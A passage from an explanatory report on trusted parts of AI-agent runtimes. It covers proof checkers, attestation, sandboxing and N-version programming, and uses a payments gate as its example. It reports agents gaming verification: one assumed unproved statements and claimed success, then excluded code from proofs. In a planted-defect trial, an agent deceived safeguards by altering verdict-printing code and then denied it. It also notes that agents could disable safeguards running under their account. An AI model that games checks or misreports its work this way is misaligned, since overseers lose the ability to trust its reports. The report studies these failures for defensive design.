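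- **Execution integrity:** a call runs only if the checker accepted a proof for that tool and that input. The call runs at most once per proof, with no other agent call since the agent saw its view.

The proof is by induction over operations. Control provides a good starting state. When the agent makes a call, execution integrity means that the checker accepted the statement for this call, and sound checking means that the statement is true. Coverage means that every state the real operation passes through is also in the model, so it satisfies the conditions. A bank adapter that retries on its own would break coverage, unless the model allows for a second payment.

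The world can change while the agent is writing its proof, so the agent chooses a maximum number of maintenance steps and proves that the call would be safe after any number of steps up to that limit. If the proof arrives too late, the Airlock doesn't run the call.

Requiring a proof with every payment would add little for the daily cap, because the gate can decide each case with one comparison. The design is more useful for conditions that no program can decide in general, where the agent has to find an argument for its particular case. But the checker's task is much harder because, like the Scala compiler in TACIT, it takes its input from an agent that may be hostile. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theory in Lean, but they leave it to later work to measure how often agents find the proofs they need, and how quickly.

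### Independent and verified checkers

Lean stores complete proofs, so anyone can write another checker for them. Lwin used one such checker, nanoda, which is written in Rust, as an independent check on some of his results. It accepted all 69 candidates that it judged in one configuration and 60 of 67 in another. A rejection doesn't always mean the proof is wrong, since a second checker may lack a feature or forbid an axiom that the first one allows.

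Lean4Lean, which Mario Carneiro published in 2024, is a complete Lean checker written in Lean. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Because it is a Lean program, people can prove theorems about it, and Carneiro has started proving that it follows the rules of Lean's logic.

In MetaRocq, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues defined Rocq's logic inside Rocq, except for the module system and a few other features. They then wrote a checker and proved that it accepts exactly the proofs that the definition allows. Candle, a version of HOL Light from 2022, is proved in HOL4 to produce only theorems that follow from the rules of the logic. Because Candle is compiled with CakeML, this result also covers its machine code.

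Verus users can't recheck a stored proof in this way, because z3 normally leaves none. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* therefore modifies z3 to write a certificate with each "unsat" answer. AI agents, nearly all of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote two checkers for these certificates. Isabelle generated one from a checker with a soundness proof, and the other is written in Rust and verified with Verus. Verus relies on z3, so the agents also used the checkers to certify every z3 answer involved in verifying the checkers.

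Together, the three checker programs and 17 small examples produced 3,726 questions for z3. Both checkers certified 3,710 of the answers, and a separate verified program handled the other 16, which concerned operations on individual bits. Certification and the related translation checks took about as long as the original verification, 1,345 seconds compared with 1,405. The project's authors and agents wrote all of the code in this test, so the figures don't show how much of other people's Verus code the method would cover.

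People reviewed the specifications, but not the code or proofs that the agents wrote. Other agents helped with this review by searching for counterexamples. The project then froze each specification, using a program that blocks the implementing agents from editing it. An agent that thinks a specification is unworkable can report the problem with evidence. Freezing stops an agent from weakening the goal to make its job easier, but it doesn't correct errors that were already in the specification.

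One specification, which defines what Verus's intermediate language means, failed four of its six rounds of review, although the agents' own validator reported complete success every time. In the fourth round, a reviewer found that two programs could read the same symbol differently, so a false claim was both validated and certified. The verified checkers also had a gap in the step that prints their answers. In an early version, swapping two exit commands would have made the program print "verified" for every proof it rejected, and the program would still have passed verification. The project later verified most of this step and froze the rest.

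The project then planted defects on purpose and counted how many got past its automatic safeguards:

| Planted defect | Number planted | Passed at first | Passed after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 | |
| Mismatch between Verus's claim and the question for z3 | 39 | 0 | |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden unproved assumption | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
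| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers stopped every defect aimed at them, and all the gaps were in the ordinary code and procedures around them. The last column is weaker evidence than it seems, because the project already had this list of defects when it made the repairs. The safeguards also run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent could in principle disable them. In one trial, an agent told to deceive the safeguards altered the code that prints the verdict, then reported that it had created nothing.

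Users of these checkers still trust Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the programs that read input files, the specifications and Verus's front end. The two Verus faults in the table of soundness bugs are in that front end, so certifying z3's answers can't reveal them. The project also requires acceptance from a checker that Verus had no part in, so it doesn't depend on Verus alone. It has less protection against a misreading that its agents share, because they all come from one family of models.

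### What a checker cannot prove about itself

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it can express basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. This result, his second incompleteness theorem, applies to the logics of Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, so Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Such a proof would not be evidence of consistency anyway, because an inconsistent logic proves everything, including its own consistency.

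Gödel's second incompleteness theorem doesn't rule out a proof that a checker's code follows the rules of its logic, and MetaRocq contains one. The proof assumes that every calculation in Rocq's logic finishes. Rocq can't prove this about itself, because it would imply that the logic is consistent. Users still have to trust the logic, which people have studied for decades, but they no longer have to trust thousands of lines of code that change with every release.

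A stronger system can also prove a weaker one consistent. In 2006 John Harrison added an axiom to HOL Light asserting that a very large collection exists, and used it to prove the original logic consistent. Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory with added axioms for certain very large sets is consistent. Such proofs depend on the stronger system being consistent, and mathematicians have examined set theory far more closely than any program.

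For the payments cap, the company needs only consistency from Lean's logic. Suppose the logic is consistent and proves that the gate, as modelled, never lets a total exceed 500 dollars, but the statement is false. Then some finite sequence of proposals takes the total above 500. The logic can prove the result of any finite calculation, including a run of the model on that sequence. It would therefore prove both that the total never exceeds 500 and that it does, which a consistent logic cannot do. The same argument works for any statement that a single finite run could refute. It doesn't work for "the gate eventually answers every request", because no finite run refutes that, and a consistent logic with a false axiom could prove it even if it were false.

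Gödel's theorem also allows the company to replace its checker safely. If the company wants a faster Lean checker, it can ask for a proof, accepted by the old checker, that the new one accepts only what the rules of Lean's logic allow. The company then needs no more trust in the logic than before, although it still has to compile the new checker.

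## Ways to reduce and spread trust across the whole runtime

A better-tested ontology, a proof about the bank adapter and a second proof checker each make one trusted part more reliable. The company can also change how the parts fit together by doing without some of them, keeping a fault in one from reaching the others, running independent versions, and letting outsiders confirm which program ran.

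### Doing without a trusted part

The simplest method is to remove parts, and with the invented figures for forty adapters this did more good than perfecting the ontology.

A part can also leave the trusted base if a smaller program checks its output, as with solver certificates and translation validation. This requires a precise definition of correct output, which exists for a compiler or a solver. It doesn't help with the clock or the recipient directory, because nothing inside the runtime can check whether the date or a directory entry is correct.

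Removing code often adds an assumption somewhere else. Suppose the company replaces the directory adapter with a fixed list of its twelve suppliers inside the gate. The directory server, the network library and the code that reads the replies all leave the trusted base, but the clerk who edits the list joins it. The company can judge the change by listing the faults that could release a forbidden payment under each design and comparing the two lists. The change looks worthwhile for twelve suppliers but not for two thousand, because somebody would have to keep two thousand account numbers up to date by hand.

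### Showing outsiders which program ran

The company's auditor may accept the proof about the gate but still ask whether the company ran that gate on Tuesday, since anyone who controls the server could have swapped in a modified copy. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

Some processors can provide evidence through remote attestation:

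1. The processor loads the gate into an isolated area of memory, called an enclave, and computes a fingerprint of the program.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The signed report includes a fresh number from the auditor, so nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the verified version.

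The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, the secrecy of the key, and the software that checks the report. Attackers have extracted such keys from some processors. Even a genuine report shows only which program ran, so a gate that counts Ruth Olsen's two accounts as two recipients would pass all three steps.

Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting a chip maker. A prover runs a program and produces a short proof that the output follows from the program and its input. Anyone can check the proof without running the program again, and some kinds keep the input private. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching such a proof to an agent's actions. The method first translates the policy into arithmetic, in which 0 stands for true and any positive number for false. The statement "*t* equals *u*" becomes *(t − u)²*, "A and B" becomes the sum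 of the two values, and "A or B" becomes their product. None of the values can be negative, so the sum is 0 only if both are 0, and the product is 0 only if at least one is.

For the payments gate, "the new total is the old total plus the amount" becomes

*(new − old − a)²*

For Harbour Print's invoice this is (470 − 350 − 120)² = 0. If the assistant claimed the same new total for a payment of 130, the value would be 100. A separate range check gives 0 if the new total is at most 500 and 1 otherwise. The payment obeys the rule when the two values add up to 0, and the cryptographic proof would show that they do.

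Gabbay presents the mathematics but not yet a working system. The certificate would not establish whether the policy was wise, whether the additional policy compiler that translates it has bugs, or whether the proof system's settings were chosen properly.

Grigor and colleagues compare enclaves and cryptographic proofs with two other methods. In re-execution, a group of computers runs the same program, and the result most of them produce is accepted. To produce a notarised transcript, a separate party takes part in an encrypted web connection without being able to read it, then signs a commitment to what was exchanged.

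| Method | What the outsider must trust | Approximate cost, compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The chip maker and the enclave | 1 to 1.3 times |
| Re-execution | An honest majority, and a program that always gives the same result | One full run per member |
| Notarised transcript | The notary and the service at the other end | 2 to 5 times |
| Cryptographic proof | The cryptography | 100 to 10,000 times |

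Cryptographic proofs take too much computation for a large language model, but perhaps not for the gate. Amazon's Cedar decides a request in about 10 microseconds, so if proving the decision took 10,000 times as long, it would take a tenth of a second. Somebody would first have to rewrite the check as equations. A notarised transcript suits the bank adapter better, because it could show the auditor that the bank replied "accepted".

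One system can use different methods for different components. Grigor and colleagues prove that such a combination is sound against any attacker that all of its methods can withstand, so the weakest method limits the whole system. They assume that outside services behave as specified, so the theorem doesn't cover a bank that pays the same request twice.

### Keeping a fault in one place

The software that checks attestation reports has its own trusted base. Each chip maker uses its own report format, and cloud companies add wrappers around it. Trustee, an open-source checking service, has 11 plug-ins for different platforms. They all run inside one program with its full privileges, so a bug in the plug-in for a rare chip can corrupt the results for every other chip.

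*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) moves the code for each platform into a separate WebAssembly component. A general host program runs the component in a sandbox, limits its computation, and blocks its network access unless someone the operator trusts has signed the component. The host also records the component's fingerprint in the signed result.

They then distinguish two trusted bases. The host's security depends on the host program, the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime and its compiler. The correctness of a result depends on these and on the component for the platform being checked. A faulty component for Intel's chips can still produce false results about those chips, but it can't read the host's signing key or alter a result about AMD's. This isolation holds only if the host ignores the platform name that the component reports. Otherwise a malicious component for another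 platform could give its platform as Intel, and the host would judge its output by Intel's rules.

Every platform now depends on the sandbox. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues count two past flaws in Wasmtime's compiler that could have let a component escape the sandbox on the most common family of processors. One was the address fault from March 2023. Checking an AMD report in the sandbox took 3.67 times as long as with ordinary code, though the difference fell to under 3 milliseconds when the host did the cryptography. The components for two Intel designs were slightly faster than Trustee's existing plug-ins, but only because they used a faster library. They were about three times slower than ordinary code using that library.

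The payments company could give each of its forty adapters its own sandbox and credentials. The cap would then depend on only three adapters and the sandboxing, which still wouldn't catch a wrong amount from the bank adapter.

### Independent versions of the same program

The most direct protection against a faulty part is a second one that doesn't share the fault. In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The approach was modeled on hardware, where spare components help because they wear out at different times. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led group cautions that the success of redundancy in hardware doesn't automatically carry over to design mistakes.

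*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, working alone, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of another, heavily tested version.

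Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently.

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

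The result of Knight and Leveson's statistical test was about 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had tested.

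Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the main advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the study used a casual process and classroom programmers, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem, with its six-page specification, was too small. They also cited their own six-version experiment, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

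Knight and Leveson answered that voting compares outputs, so it matters whether versions fail on the same input, and that the UCLA group had published no failure rates. Two versions with different faults can fail together if the same kind of input triggers both. Knight and Leveson also said that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ.

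The strongest supporting evidence came from NASA's group, which included John Kelly, one of the critics. It tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that they did not fail independently. The objection that the programmers were students still has some merit, because all of these experiments used students and nobody had shown whether professionals would share more or fewer mistakes.

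Redundancy did help in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and groups of three that voted failed on about 0.004%, roughly 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times, so it is a mistake to rely on a failure rate calculated by multiplying the rates of the individual versions.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't feasibly show that software meets an extremely low failure rate. American aviation rules, for example, allow critical systems about one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

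### Two checks with one blind spot

A second check helps much less when both checks can fail for the same reason. Suppose the company runs two checks on every change to the gate, and each misses 1% of errors. If the misses are unrelated, together they miss only 1% of 1% of errors, or 0.01%.

If a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as the same misreading of the owner's rule, both checks miss those errors, which are 0.1% of the total. Each check's other misses, 0.9% of errors, are still unrelated, so they overlap on about 0.008% of errors. In total, about 0.11% of errors get past both checks, 11 times as many as before.

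A third check that shares the misreading would remove most of the 0.008% but none of the 0.1%. The company would gain more from a check that doesn't share it, even one that is worse in other respects.

It can also estimate the overlap by planting errors and counting how many get past both checks. Of 5,000 planted errors, an average of about 0.5 would get past both checks if they were unrelated, compared with about five for the checks in this example. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, though, and people are unlikely to think of planting errors that come from a shared misreading.

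### When one model writes everything

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cost was the main obstacle to writing many versions of a program, and people have begun to experiment with the approach again now that language models have made code cheap. But the same models make it easy for one author to produce the specification, code, proof and tests.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a large project of this kind at the German security company secunet. AI agents, first using GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8, wrote encryption and secure messaging software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proofs. A human supervisor chose between options but wrote no code. The verifier, GNATprove, accepted 49,280 statements about nearly 78,000 lines of code. Most of these concern run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array.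 Only a few components, including the basic hash functions, are proved to compute the right result.

Philipp put several weaker checks behind the proofs, because the proofs missed real defects:

| Check | What it compares | Example of what it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The code with its specification, for every input | Prevents memory errors and overflows |
| Known-answer tests | Outputs with published correct answers, for chosen inputs | An encoder that was right only for the smallest of several settings |
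| Tests against other software | Behaviour with independent programs such as OpenSSH | Two values in the wrong order in the recipe for an encryption key |
| Timing tools | Running time with different secrets | Code whose speed could reveal a secret |
| Human review | Specifications and shortcuts with what the supervisor wanted | Unproved statements that the agent had told the verifier to assume |

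GNATprove accepted the program with the key error. The first exchange of messages with OpenSSH also seemed to work, because that stage uses only one of the two swapped values, but the first encrypted message came out wrong. Known-answer tests found the encoder fault only at the larger settings.

Both defects were found using something the agent hadn't written, official answers in one case and another team's program in the other. Philipp names the agent's own tests as a remaining risk, because an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same wrong assumption in each, and nobody audited those tests separately.

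In a different kind of failure, the agent told the verifier to assume statements it couldn't prove, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding whole pieces of code from the proof with a setting that also has legitimate uses. The ban still depends on written instructions and human review.

Philipp's list of remaining risks also includes specifications that don't match the standard, timing leaks the tools don't trigger, the unproved code around the random number source and network connections, and the ordinary compiler that produced the program. The project took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in fees for three of the components. Philipp estimates the saving at 20 to 40 times, based on a single comparison with a junior developer.

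Suppose one model writes the payments gate's specification, code, proof and tests, and treats each bank account as a separate recipient. All four then share the mistake, and together they protect against it no better than one of them would alone. A bank statement that shows two payments to Ruth Olsen would expose it.

Philipp suggests having independent agents derive implementations and tests from the same standard, which would also make it easy to measure how often they fail together. This is worth trying, but using a second model may not add much independence. Models learn from much of the same text, and even students with different backgrounds at distant universities made the same geometrical mistakes. Giving the agents different information probably matters more than using different models. One could work from the owner's sentence, and another from last year's bank statements with the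 owner's verdict on each day's payments.

### How regulated fields treat trusted tools

Aviation, security certification and other high-risk industries have long had to decide how much evidence a trusted tool needs.

In avionics, the standard DO-330, published in 2011, sets out how to qualify a software tool. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces some required work and nobody verifies its output. The amount of evidence depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the software is. A code generator can introduce an error into the aircraft's software, so for the most critical software it must meet the strictest of five levels. An analysis tool can only miss an error, so it must meet one of the two least strict levels, and the stricter of these applies if engineers use its results to skip other work on critical software. By this reasoning, a company that stops testing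 its gate because it has a proof should demand more evidence about the proof checker than a company that keeps testing. Qualification covers one use in one project, so the next project has to justify the tool again.

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The developer states what the product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions about its environment. A licensed laboratory then examines the product at one of seven assurance levels, from functional testing to a formally verified design. The level measures how closely the laboratory examined the product, so a product with modest security claims can reach a high level. Even the highest level doesn't require a proof about the code.

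An assurance case is a structured argument that links a main claim to the evidence for it. Here the main claim would be that no supplier receives more than 500 dollars a day. The evidence would be the proof about the gate, the clerk's check of 300 past payments, the fault tests of the bank adapter, and the bank's confirmation that only one credential can move money. This format suits a runtime well because it can combine very different kinds of evidence.

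A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe. Many practitioners now write down the reasons a claim might be false along with the support for it.

As of October 2026, no certification body appears to have published a tool qualification, a Common Criteria certificate or an accepted assurance case for an agent runtime. Some components have been used separately in regulated systems, such as the CompCert compiler in nuclear control software. Certification works best for a fixed product with a fixed use, but a runtime gets new adapters whenever its owner connects a new tool. The gate and the proof checker change less often, so it would make sense to certify them first.

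### Where the checking stops

Every method described here relies on something else that must be trusted. An auditor who reads an enclave's report relies on the program that checks it, that program may run in a sandbox, and the sandbox relies on a compiler. Philosophers call this the regress of justification. A chain of reasons must stop somewhere, return to its starting point, or go on forever, and only the first two are possible in practice.

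Some people hold that the chain of checking ends when a person reads something short enough to understand, such as HOL Light's 400-line kernel. Philipp leaves the engineer as the final judge of whatever the machine can't decide. But readers share misunderstandings too, so the four students who compared cosines would probably have approved one another's code.

Others think no final check is needed if there are enough different ones, since a false result would have to get past all of them. Diverse double-compiling and independent proof kernels rest on this idea. The objection is that we need evidence that the checks differ. Knight and Leveson showed that having separate authors is not enough to make programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli showed that tests can't establish independence where failures must be extremely rare.

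Regulators and insurers tend to treat stopping at a given level of checking as a decision to accept the remaining risk. Suppose a further check costs $3,000 a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss from 2% to 1%. It would save $1,000 a year on average, less than it costs, so the company does without it. This calculation requires estimates that may be little better than guesses, and the people who accept the risk aren't always the ones who would bear the loss.

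The three views conflict less when the company applies them to separate parts of the runtime. Checking a proof with unrelated kernels takes little work, so it is sensible to rely on that diversity and go no further. Somebody who knows what the owner meant has to decide whether Ruth Olsen is one recipient or two. The company can't read the processor's design or afford a second one, so it has to accept the risk of trusting it. The bank's daily limit of 2,000 dollars lets the company estimate how much it could lose in a day as a result.
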